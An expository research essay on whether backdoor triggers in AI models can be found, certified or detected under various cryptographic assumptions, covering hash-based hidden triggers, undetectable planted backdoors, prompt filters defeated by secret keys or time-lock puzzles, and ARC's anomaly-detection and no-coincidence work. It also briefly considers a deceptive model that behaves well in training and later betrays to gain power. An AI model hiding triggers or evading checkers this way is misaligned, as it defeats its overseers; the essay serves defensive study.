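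If the planting process sometimes fails, the inverter might return bits from one of the failures. But Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if one-way functions don't exist, an inverter can choose nearly at random among all the bits that lead to M. So if 99% of planted triggers work, about 99% of the recovered ones will too.

### What the checker needs to know

This method works only if the planting process is efficient. It does not catch an attacker who spends exponential time solving a hard puzzle and uses the answer as a trigger.

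The checker must also know the process, or at least that it has a short description. If the checker knows only that a short description exists, it can invert a function that picks a random program of d bits, runs it to get a model and a proposed trigger, and outputs the model and C's verdict on the trigger. Given M and the verdict "bad", the inverter returns a program and random bits that produce M with a working trigger. Without C, the inverter could return a different program from the attacker's, one that produces M but lists a harmless input as the trigger.

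The function picks the attacker's program with probability 2⁻ᵈ. An inverter that fails on a fraction δ of all outputs could therefore fail on a fraction of up to 2ᵈδ of the attacker's models. If d is 20, the checker can compensate by making δ about a million times smaller, but if d is 1,000, compensating this way is infeasible.

A long and secret planting program does not necessarily protect the attacker, because something had to write it. If a short program could have written it efficiently, then writing it and running it together form one efficient process with a short description. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) proves a similar result about Bloom filters, compact data structures that record which items are in a set but sometimes wrongly report an item as present. Earlier attacks on these filters relied on knowing the source code. The paper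 shows that if one-way functions do not exist, a single attack can find errors without the code in every filter that saves a worthwhile amount of space. The attack's running time is polynomial in the time it took to generate the filter's code.

Inverters also fail on a small fraction of outputs. If a checker's inverter fails on one model in 1,000, an attacker with a copy of the inverter can plant triggers in about 1,000 models, test each one, and release one that defeats it. But this procedure is also efficient, so it has its own inverter. As in Heuristica, the side with polynomially more time tends to win.

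The earlier caveat about input lengths also applies to inverters. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) allows for a function that is easy to invert at some lengths and hard at others, so attackers might be able to hide triggers safely in models of certain sizes.

### Triggers that nobody knows

The method fails for natural triggers because training outputs only a model. An inverter can find a random seed that leads to the same model, but rerunning training from that seed doesn't reveal the trigger.

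A complete record of the training run would not help much either. Suppose an efficient algorithm could find a trigger in a typical model given the seed that produced it. A checker without the seed could use an inverter to pick a nearly random seed from those that produce the same model, then run the algorithm on it. The algorithm would succeed about as often as with the real seed, because whether an input is a trigger depends only on the model. So if the checker cannot find a trigger, knowing the seed does not let the trainer find one either.

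Impagliazzo and Levin distinguish problems that are hard only for other people from problems that are also hard for the person who makes them. In Pessiland, all hard problems are of the second kind.

Knowing that a trigger exists may not help anyone find it. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2019) proves that if NP is hard on average, then either one-way functions exist or some search problem is hard on average even though every instance has a solution. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so it must have such a search problem. Given an instance, we can build a model that misbehaves exactly when its input contains a solution to that instance. Anyone who knows how such a model was built can be certain it has a trigger, but no efficient algorithm reliably finds one. A buyer could refuse all such models, but could not reliably find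 the dangerous inputs in order to block only those.

That construction builds models by hand, and nothing shows that training produces similar ones. In some cases, natural triggers may be as easy to find as planted ones. For example, if a planting process produces every model at least 1/k times as often as training does, an inverter that fails on a fraction δ of planted models fails on at most a fraction kδ of trained ones.

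The model with thousands of conditions shows when this helps. Suppose a process picks the conditions at random, without first choosing a secret string. Compared with this process, the attacker's planting process favours sets of conditions with many solutions, meaning strings that meet every condition. It produces a set with twice the average number of solutions twice as often, and a set with a hundredth of the average number a hundredth as often. An inverter for the planted version therefore also works on most random sets with a near-average number of solutions, but it might fail on sets with far fewer.

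A lab might test its checker by planting triggers in a thousand models and find that the checker recovers all of them. In Pessiland, that result would be weak evidence that the checker can find natural triggers, because no efficient planting process produces the hard cases often enough for them to appear in the test.

### Who is at risk

An attacker cannot deliberately use a trigger that nobody can find, so such a trigger is no use for blackmail or sabotage. But users can still hit it by accident. If one input in a trillion is a trigger and a service answers two billion prompts a day, users will hit one about every 500 days. After the first accident, anyone who recognises what happened, including the attacker, can send the same input to every copy of the model.

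The lab could expect to find such a trigger first if it ran a trillion tests on similar inputs. That would take about as much computing as serving users for 500 days. The tests would not help with a trigger like the one in Hilton's example, which many users might set off at once when 2032 arrived.

Impagliazzo expects that in Pessiland, general problem-solving methods would fail in most fields, and progress would come slowly, from a better understanding of each field. For a checker, this would mean studying how trained networks in particular work.

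### Random puzzles are as hard as any

Pessiland is defined as having some efficient process that produces hard puzzles, however strange that process may be. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that for certain NP problems, including versions of tiling and graph colouring, instances picked uniformly at random are as hard as those from any efficient process, so the process need not be strange.

The proof disguises a puzzle from an arbitrary process as a random instance of one fixed problem. Suppose the process turns 1,000 coin flips into a puzzle, and it produces a particular puzzle P with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. Then 2⁷⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of flips lead to P.

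1. Pick a random list of 2³⁰⁰ sequences. A short formula describes the list, so nobody has to write it out. At least half the time, some sequence on it leads to P.
2. Compute a 301-bit fingerprint of P, using a randomly chosen scrambling formula.
3. Pose a new puzzle: "Find a sequence on the list that leads to a puzzle with this fingerprint, and solve that puzzle."

Any given other puzzle shares P's fingerprint with probability 2⁻³⁰¹. The list has only 2³⁰⁰ sequences, so at least half the time no other puzzle on it matches, and anyone who solves the new puzzle has also solved P. The fingerprint is close to a random string because its length is matched to how rarely P comes up, so an algorithm that handles most random fingerprints also handles most puzzles from the original process. The right length may be unknown, but there are only about 1,000 possibilities, so the solver can guess and repeat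 the reduction many times.

If the catastrophe detector C is fast and reliable, a good heuristic for this fixed problem would let a checker search for triggers in typical models from every efficient training process. No such heuristic exists in Pessiland, though trained models might still be easy to search. Bogdanov and Trevisan call the problem "somewhat artificial" and say that how to apply the theory to natural distributions is still an open question.

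### Learning without one-way functions

In Pessiland, prediction is much easier than search. Suppose an unknown program of 1,000 bits prints a sequence of 0s and 1s. With unlimited time, a predictor could run all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, keep those that match the sequence so far, and predict the next bit by majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

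Impagliazzo and Levin realised that an inverter could replace this enormous vote. Their function takes a random program, runs it for a limited time and outputs the start of what it prints. Inverting the function on the observed bits picks a program nearly at random from those that fit them, and running that program a little longer gives a prediction. They called this "universal extrapolation" and stated that it is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. If one-way functions do exist, they yield functions with a secret key whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without the key, so the observer can learn nothing from them. The 1990 paper left out the details of the proof, which Hirahara and Nanashima supplied in 2023.

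In 1993, Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton applied the idea to learning from labelled examples. They showed that without one-way functions, a learner can predict a typical function drawn from a samplable distribution if the inputs are also samplable and chosen independently of the function. Hirahara and Nanashima, who suggest renaming Pessiland "Learnabilica", removed the independence condition. Their learner also works without knowing the processes that produce the function and the inputs. If those processes depend on s secret bits, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to s/α² to come within α of the best possible error rate.

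### A defence for typical functions

This kind of learning gives a runtime defence in Pessiland. The derivation uses the rules of ARC's attacker-defender game, except that the attacker doesn't choose the original function f or the input distribution D. Instead, f comes from a known, efficient training process with a random seed of s bits, and an efficient process samples from D.

1. The defender draws m inputs from D and labels them by running the suspect function.
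2. An inverter finds a nearly random seed whose trained model would give the same labels.
3. The defender trains a model from that seed and runs it on the suspect input.
4. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and raises the alarm if most of the new models disagree with the suspect function.

A modest number of examples is enough because the seed holds only s bits of information. Each label that is hard to predict reveals something about the seed, so only a limited number of labels can be hard to predict. A standard calculation shows that after m examples, the average chance of a wrong prediction is at most about 0.7s/m, plus the inverter's failure rate.

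The inverter works on most batches labelled by f, because those labels come from the known training process. It also works on most batches labelled by an altered function f\*, even though f\* may not resemble anything that process produces. As in the original voting argument, most small batches miss the altered inputs, so their labels match f's. The trigger is a random draw from D, so the new models predict f's answer on it as accurately as on any other input. The defender must use only the labels and never the code of f\*, because an inverter might fail on that code.

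With a 256-bit seed, about 180,000 examples bring the prediction error down to 0.1%. Ignoring the inverter's failures, a defender who takes enough votes raises a false alarm at most 0.2% of the time and misses at most 0.4% of triggers. This works as long as f and f\* disagree on fewer than one input in 900,000. If the defender knew nothing about training and had to treat a trillion 16-bit weights as the secret, the limit would be about one input in 6 × 10¹⁶.

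This defence allows the attacker unlimited time to choose f\*, so it can catch triggers that the recovery method cannot find because they took too long to plant.

The closest published theorem is Christiano and colleagues' result that efficiently learnable classes are efficiently defendable. That theorem requires a learner that succeeds on every function in the class, but the learner here succeeds only on most functions from the training process. The derivation fails if the attacker can choose any f.

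An attacker with limited time has less freedom to choose a function f that is hard to learn. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner also works on atypical functions, but its running time grows exponentially with their computational depth. Roughly, depth measures how much longer an object's shortest description becomes if it must produce the object quickly. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that a process running for t steps rarely produces anything with depth much greater than log t. So if a short program chooses f, the learner's running time is usually polynomial in that program's running time.

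The computation could still take too long. Each function to be inverted includes an entire training run. Even if each inversion took no longer than a 12-day training run, 2,000 votes would take more than 60 years on the data centre imagined earlier. The defender would have to do this only once per model, and could then use the retrained models to judge every later input.

Natural triggers are again a partial exception. If a trigger is a quirk of one seed, most of the retrained models will give the normal answer on it, and the defender will flag it at runtime even though no efficient search would have found it beforehand. If most seeds that fit the labels lead to the same bad behaviour, the defender will miss it, as with any defence based on retraining.

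### Recent work on learnable inputs

The derivation assumes that an efficient process samples the inputs. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this assumption can help by constructing a class of functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn over arbitrary inputs, but only polynomially many over samplable ones. Every function in the class returns 0 outside a particular set of inputs and can return anything inside it. The set is "evasive", meaning that an efficient process can place substantial probability on only a small number of its members, so the learner can memorise their labels.

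A defender could use the same learner in the voting defence whenever D is samplable, even though the class's VC dimension is exponential. But functions in this class generally require circuits of exponential size, so the result does not apply to neural networks that anyone could run. Blanc and colleagues also prove a version for circuits of polynomial size, but it assumes that one-way functions exist, and in Pessiland they do not. Neither result strengthens the Pessiland defence, because that defence is for typical functions and these learners must handle every function in a class.

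David Xiao used an oracle to construct a hypothetical world that has no one-way functions. In that world, a fast learner can learn all circuits up to a certain size when the input distribution is samplable, but no fast learner can do so for arbitrary distributions. The absence of one-way functions may therefore not be enough to defend against attackers who can choose an input distribution that no efficient process could produce.

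Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, extend their earlier work to predict every efficiently generated sequence, including untypical ones. They assume that it is easy to estimate the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string. This assumption holds if NP has errorless heuristics, so the result holds in Heuristica, at least as the 2026 survey by Goldberg and colleagues defines it. There, the voting defence should cover every small circuit over samplable inputs. The assumption might be false in Pessiland.

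Finding a short description of what a function does may be hard even where predicting its answers is easy. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, study the problem of estimating the length of the shortest program that agrees with most of a set of labelled examples. The difficulty depends on a number ℓ, roughly how many bits of hint a program needs to generate an example. In Pessiland, estimating the length to within a factor proportional to ℓ is easy on average, but estimating it to within a slightly smaller factor is hard for some samplable distribution. A defender could therefore predict a function's answers well without being able to tell how short a program could give the same answers. If an explanation of a model had to be close to the shortest such program, even an accurate predictor might not help a checker find one.

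## What if cryptography works?

If one-way functions exist, the checker can no longer use the inverter that recovered planted triggers in Pessiland. How much an attacker can then hide depends on which kinds of cryptography are possible. Minicrypt has one-way functions, and Cryptomania adds public-key encryption. Cryptographers also study the stronger assumption that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which is not part of Impagliazzo's 1995 classification.

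When an attacker designs the model, three of the four tasks already fail in Minicrypt: trigger search, certification and the estimation of very small failure rates. For the fourth, runtime detection, the known proofs that an attacker can defeat a detector that reads the whole model also assume obfuscation.

### A password in the weights

A well-run website stores a scrambled version of each user's password, called a hash, instead of the password itself. It computes the hash with a one-way function. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the hashes can test guesses but cannot work backwards from a hash to the password.

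A trigger can hide in a model in the same way. The model stores a hash and misbehaves only when the hash of its input matches it. Finding the trigger means inverting the one-way function, which is infeasible even for a checker who has the full code and a perfect catastrophe detector C. If the trigger is a string of 128 random bits, a checker who tried 10²⁰ strings a second would need about 100 billion years to try them all.

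Runtime detection is easy here because the checker can see the comparison. The checker can attach an alarm that goes off whenever the hashes match. A random input would cause a false alarm about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. The alarm doesn't use C, so it works even when the bad output looks harmless. The checker can also rewrite the comparison to always return "no match", which removes the trigger without revealing it.

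This is mechanistic anomaly detection under ideal conditions. Any explanation of the model's usual behaviour relies on the hashes not matching, and the trigger makes them match.

Certification fails, however, even with the comparison in plain view. The following derivation uses a fact that Impagliazzo mentions, that one-way functions yield pseudorandom generators. These programs stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose the model's hash function is a generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, and consider two versions of the model:

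- In the dangerous version, the stored string is the hash of a secret password.
- In the harmless version, the stored string is 256 random bits. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible passwords, so the chance that any of them matches is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

An efficient certifier that cleared even 1% of the harmless models and no dangerous ones would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, so none can exist if the generator is secure. A secure generator also rules out an efficient algorithm that estimates failure rates to within a constant factor, since it would have to output zero for nearly all the harmless models and more than zero for the dangerous ones. Sampling can still measure failure rates high enough to show up in tests.

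### Planted and clean models that look alike

Refusing every model that contains a password check would not be enough to protect a buyer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can tell some models with planted triggers from clean models produced by an honest training algorithm. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a restricted class of deep networks, even a checker with unlimited time can barely tell the two kinds apart from their weights.

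Both theorems are about inspecting a model that is not in use. Even if a model passes every feasible inspection, its bad behaviour can still be detectable when the trigger arrives.

### Detectors that stay outside the model

The password alarm works because the detector can read the model's code. Many safety filters have access only to the model's prompts or answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters whose designers can query a language model but cannot see its weights, and proves that such filters fail for some specially designed models.

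If one-way functions exist, then for some models no polynomial-time filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, provided that the model and the attacker share a secret key. If public-key encryption exists, the attacker needs only the model's public key instead of a shared secret, and the filter fails even if it has that key too. Minicrypt has one-way functions but no public-key encryption, while Cryptomania has both.

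A third result uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. If these exist, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can miss harmful instructions that the model has time to unlock. This matters in practice because a filter usually uses less computation than the model it guards. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting where filters on the model's answers fail, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

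A detector that reads the weights is in a better position than a filter outside the model. If a model uses a secret key to decode a prompt, the key must be somewhere in the model, and the detector might find it or watch the decoded message appear. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model's internals cannot make it safe.

Reading the model also matters because cryptography rules out fast learning from examples, even for fairly simple functions. The voting defence ignores the code and has to learn the function's normal behaviour this way. Servedio reports that, under assumptions similar to the hardness of factoring, no fast learner exists for circuits with a fixed number of layers of majority gates. A majority gate, a simple kind of artificial neuron, outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1.

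Letting the learner choose its own inputs made decision trees easy to learn, but it does not always help. Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed that if a public-key system stays secure when attackers can have other messages decrypted, its decryption function is hard to learn even with chosen inputs. But the code of a decryption function contains the key, so a defender who reads the code has information that a learner lacks. These results do not rule out a defence that uses that information.

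### A theorem against detectors that read everything

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is harder to understand. An indistinguishability obfuscator guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer who sees a rewritten version of one can tell which one it was.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator both exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. In their proof, all n-bit inputs are equally likely, and the attacker changes the function's answer on only one of them. For any polynomial p, no polynomial-time detector can keep winning the attacker-defender game with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n) as n grows. For example, no such detector can win 51% of games at every input length.

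A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. If inputs have 256 bits and each function can be described in a trillion bits, the VC dimension is at most a trillion, and the earlier bound of 15dε puts the voting defence's error at most at about 10⁻⁶⁴. The defender has all the evidence it needs, but no efficient method can extract it.

The one-way function yields a function whose outputs look random, and whose code the attacker can release with the output for the trigger missing. Someone who has that code can compute every other output, but the missing one still looks random to them, so a detector cannot work out what the original function would have answered on the trigger. The obfuscator hides the fact that anyone changed the function. Without it, the exception would be as visible in the code as a password check.

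A successful detector would break one of the assumptions, and a third function helps show why. This function gives the same answers as the original on every input, but its code, before obfuscation, treats the trigger as an exception, as the altered function's code does. A detector that wins 51% of games raises the alarm 2 percentage points more often when it receives the altered function and the trigger than when it receives the original and a random input. If the original is replaced with the third function, and the third function is then replaced with the altered one, at least one of these two steps must change the alarm rate by 1 point or more.

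If the rate changes in the first step, the detector has distinguished two programs that behave identically, which breaks the obfuscator. If it changes in the second step, the detector has distinguished the correct value of the missing output from the wrong one. That output should look like a coin flip, so the detector has broken the pseudorandom function and therefore the one-way function it is built from.

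The theorem matters only when bad outputs look normal, like the robber's fake footage. A reliable C would catch any bad output that looks abnormal, however well the attacker had obfuscated the code.

### Why obfuscation alone is not enough

Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible even if P = NP. The circuit-shrinking method from Algorithmica is a perfect obfuscator because it turns programs that behave identically into the same circuit. Detection is still easy in Algorithmica, because obfuscation hides how a program was written, and the checker doesn't need to know that to find triggers and learn normal behaviour.

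Outside Algorithmica, obfuscation brings one-way functions with it. Tal Moran and Alon Rosen showed in 2013 that it cannot exist in Pessiland, and a short argument shows why:

1. Take a program that always outputs 0 and obfuscate it, using some random bits. If one-way functions do not exist, an inverter can usually look at the result and find random bits that produce it.
2. Take any circuit of the same size and obfuscate that instead. Ask the inverter for random bits that would have produced this result from the always-0 program.
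3. If the circuit never outputs 1, the inverter usually succeeds, because the two programs behave identically and their obfuscated versions look alike. If the circuit outputs 1 on some input, the inverter must fail, because obfuscation preserves behaviour.

The procedure can therefore decide whether any given circuit is satisfiable, which would put us in Algorithmica. If we ignore the possibility that problems are easy at some input lengths and hard at others, this rules out obfuscation in Heuristica and Pessiland. Obfuscation is also impossible in Minicrypt, because combining it with one-way functions gives public-key encryption, which Minicrypt lacks. The theorem against runtime detection therefore applies only in Cryptomania, and only if obfuscation is possible there.

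### The gap between one-way functions and obfuscation

Nobody seems to have proved that one-way functions alone can defeat a runtime detector that reads the whole model, but nobody has a detector that works for every model in Minicrypt either. The password is easy to catch because the attacker doesn't disguise the comparison. Thomas Read's formula evaded a gate-by-gate check without any cryptography, and an attacker in Minicrypt may have ways of scrambling code that fall short of full obfuscation but are enough to evade a detector.

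ARC says the theorem might also hold without the obfuscator if the pseudorandom function is "private", meaning that the code with one output missing does not reveal which output that is. Cryptographers have built such functions from standard assumptions about lattices, which also support public-key encryption. ARC does not prove that these functions would be enough. If they are, runtime detection could fail in Cryptomania even if obfuscation is impossible, though the question would remain open for Minicrypt.

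Another open case is shallow circuits, specifically those of logarithmic depth. The longest chain of gates in such a circuit grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, so for a million input bits its length is some fixed multiple of 20. Any such circuit of polynomial size can be rewritten as a polynomial-size logical formula, so this is the same open problem as the earlier one about formulas. Christiano and colleagues posed it again in the 2025 conference version of their paper, and it still appears to be open as of December 2026.

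A neural network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision is a shallow circuit in this sense, because adding k numbers takes a depth of about log k. An efficient defence for shallow circuits would cover a single pass through such a network. It might not cover a language model that writes thousands of words, because the model feeds each word back in, which can make the whole computation much deeper.

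If the usual factoring-type assumptions hold, the defence could not rely on learning, so it would have to use the code. The theorem against detection does not settle whether such a defence is possible, because it assumes a class rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, and shallow circuits may not be rich enough.

Recent work has mostly made planted triggers harder to find in a model at rest. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other constructions from 2026, both aimed at image classifiers. One comes with a proof that no efficient test can detect it, and the other with experimental evidence that it survives several defences.

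### Does ordinary training produce obfuscated models?

No one has shown that cryptography works. The theorem against runtime detection lets the attacker design both the original function and the altered one, and in the proof both are obfuscated programs with random-looking outputs. A buyer who refused such programs would reject both the clean one and the dangerous one. Bogdanov and colleagues similarly criticise work from 2024 that used obfuscation to plant triggers in a class of neural networks and language models, because even the honest models in that work must contain obfuscated circuits.

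Obfuscation is also far too inefficient to use on a real model. In 2017, an obfuscated version of a program that only checked whether 32 bits were all 1 took up nearly 12 gigabytes. In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues still described obfuscation-based constructions as far from practical.

Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing a result because its examples are contrived. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, programs that control digital money, by exploiting a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The theft is a good reason to take deliberate attacks seriously, but it is weak evidence about natural triggers, because ordinary training involves no attacker searching for flaws to exploit.

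Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense, and ARC notes that most trained networks remain largely opaque to researchers who try to reverse-engineer them. But better tools could overcome that opacity, which is a much weaker property than resistance to every efficient algorithm. No one has proved that trained networks have the stronger property. A developer may also have training records, whereas the defender in the theorem never sees the attacker's secret key, with which detection would be easy.

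There is some evidence that cryptographic hardness can arise without anyone designing it. Bogdanov and colleagues study networks whose first layer compresses the input using random weights that stay fixed during training. Such layers are a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between points. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they do not stretch or squeeze distances too much. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even honestly trained networks of this kind have pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output but that no efficient algorithm can find.

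If one input in such a pair should raise an alarm and the other should not, the network might respond to both in the same way, which would make one of them a natural trigger. Nobody has shown that these pairs include dangerous cases. The theorem also does not cover networks with a trained first layer, which most networks have.

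## Do distinct mechanisms always leave a detectable difference?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that detection can succeed even where NP problems are hard, because a real model has structure that an arbitrary puzzle lacks. If a model can reach the same output by two different mechanisms, its computation should differ between the two cases, and a detector might find that difference without solving a hard search problem. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, tried this idea on an arithmetic example in a December 2022 ARC post.

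### One test, two reasons to pass

The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It picks a random a smaller than n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Primes pass for every a, and most composite numbers fail within a few tries. But a few composites, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. There are 646 of them below a billion, compared with about 51 million primes.

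The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. So a² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ on division by 11, and a¹⁶ on division by 17. The exponents 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, so a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 in all three cases, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes divides a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave remainder 0 on division by that prime. So a⁵⁶¹ − a is always a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561.

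A prime passes because it has no smaller factors, while 561 passes because its factors happen to fit a particular pattern. In the vault example, passing the test corresponds to predicted footage of a diamond, a prime to a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Someone who tries the test on random numbers will almost never find a Carmichael number, and may conclude that "passes" means "prime". That conclusion can mislead them when they search for a number that passes and also has some other property. For example, if they require a multiple of 11 greater than 11, every number the search returns is a Carmichael number, because no such multiple is prime. Similarly, the planner that accepts any good-looking footage can end up selecting actions that tamper with the camera.

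For numbers, the Miller-Rabin test is better. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. The test starts from aⁿ⁻¹ and keeps halving the exponent, checking for any other square root of 1. With n = 561 and a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is another square root of 1, so 561 is not prime. At least three quarters of the choices of a expose any given odd composite, so 20 random rounds miss one with probability below one in a trillion.

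### Finding the better test

Christiano worries that training might produce something like the Fermat test and that nobody would be able to find the equivalent of Miller-Rabin. Miller-Rabin is only slightly more complicated, but nothing in the Fermat test suggests it, and a slightly more complicated algorithm can be much harder to learn. Mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they found a robust fast test in the 1970s. An automatic method for improving the Fermat test would have to repeat their discovery without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano calls "a tall order".

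The most hopeful approach uses another test, a randomised form of AKS. It looks like the Fermat test with a replaced by a + X, where X is a variable. It checks whether (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ when the coefficients are reduced modulo n, treating Xʳ as 1 for some small r to keep the calculation short. Primes always pass, and composites usually fail. If there were a general way to say "take this algorithm and randomise these parts", specifying the change to the Fermat test might take fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, and finding that change might be no harder than finding the Fermat test was. Christiano did not have such a method, and even with one, training might find one algorithm more easily than the other.

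Hidden structure can also control an output without appearing anywhere in the computation, which weakens the intuition that a mechanism must be visible if it affects the answer. Take 100 workers and 100 jobs, and make a square table with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and 0 everywhere else. The determinant of the table is almost certainly non-zero if every worker can be given a different job that they can do, and is always zero otherwise. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly without ever producing an assignment of workers to jobs.

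Even so, Christiano knew of no function that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known fast way to tell which one had produced a given output. A standard problem in cryptography at least resembles one. Let N be the product of two secret primes p and q. The Jacobi symbol of x is the product of two signs, one for each prime, which is +1 if x is a square modulo that prime and −1 if it is not. The symbol is therefore +1 if x is a square modulo both primes, and also if it is a square modulo neither. Modulo 15, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 all give +1, but only 1 and 4 are squares. The symbol is easy to compute from x and N alone. Telling the two cases apart is easy with p and q as a hint, but nobody knows a fast way to do it without them. Whether this is a true counterexample depends on what "distinct mechanisms" means, since the fast method for computing the symbol never uses p or q.

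### The 20% estimate

Christiano thought there was "maybe" a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason for doubt was that the claim covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and the study of dynamical systems. Christiano had never seen a claim like it. The lack of counterexamples was weak evidence for the claim, because few people could look for them without a precise statement. Christiano still considered 20% high enough to keep the question a priority.

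Christiano does not seem to have published a revised figure. The closest thing to an update is in ARC's June 2026 research overview, which reports that many of the author's colleagues were still optimistic about mechanistic anomaly detection, although ARC had mostly set it aside.

The estimate covers both the claim that distinct mechanisms are distinguishable and the claim that dangerous behaviour always counts as a distinct mechanism. The second claim is doubtful for a deceptive model, because its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal both serve the aim of gaining power. A detector that checked only whether the model was acting for its usual reason might miss the betrayal.

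If the distinguishability claim is false, other methods fail along with anomaly detection. If no fast algorithm could recognise tampering, neither rewarding a model for reporting it honestly nor reading the model's internals would help. One of several fallbacks Christiano suggests is to protect the sensors so well that nobody could tamper with them by accident, and then argue that any planner able to do it on purpose must also be able to recognise it. The second step is harder, because a planner might find successful plans without being able to identify why they succeed.

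ARC has also considered detecting tampering by its fragility. If an AI fools two cameras and we delete the steps that fool the second, one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty vault. If an AI guards the diamond honestly, deleting half its steps might lose the diamond, but the cameras should still agree. This test fails when a robber is also attacking the cameras. Deleting half of an honest guard's steps then leaves some cameras undefended, and the pictures disagree even though the guard did nothing wrong.

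### The no-coincidence conjecture

A related idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, most mathematicians would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output.

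Let C be a reversible circuit that reads 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and an advice string π, such that:

- For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

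If we allow only inputs that end in n zeros, and count any output that ends in n zeros as bad behaviour, then P(C) means that no allowed input triggers bad behaviour.

A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2²ⁿ, or e to the power −2ⁿ. With n = 20, we would expect about a million triggers among the trillion such inputs, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 10 to the power 455,000.

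There are too few possible circuits to make up for this. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible rules on three bits to three randomly chosen wires. With n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we would not expect even one to have property P by chance. Some do have it for a structural reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, so it has no trigger. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some reason like this, which a short string can identify.

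The calculation assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. Researchers have conjectured that no efficient test can tell the two apart, and work from 2025 proved that the circuits' outputs are nearly independent.

### Less than a proof

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-complete. The reduction turns a logical formula φ into a reversible circuit on 3n bits, split into three equal blocks x, y and z. The circuit leaves its input unchanged if φ(x) is true and flips every bit of z if φ(x) is false. An input whose z block is all zeros keeps those zeros exactly when x satisfies φ, so the circuit has property P exactly when nothing satisfies φ.

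If NP equals coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof that it does. V could check these proofs, and it would reject nearly all random circuits because almost none have the property. The conjecture would then be true. Conversely, a verifier that rejected every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, would put a coNP-complete problem in NP and prove that NP equals coNP.

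ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think that NP and coNP differ. They still find the conjecture plausible because V's task is much easier than a proof checker's. V can accept any circuit whose structure might explain the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Then only the middle n bits affect whether an input ending in zeros is a trigger. Each of the 2ⁿ settings of those bits has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing a trigger, so on average one setting does, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the 37% of these circuits that have no trigger, but it may also accept the other 63%. Circuits that leave a third of their bits unchanged are so rare that this hardly affects V's error rate on random circuits.

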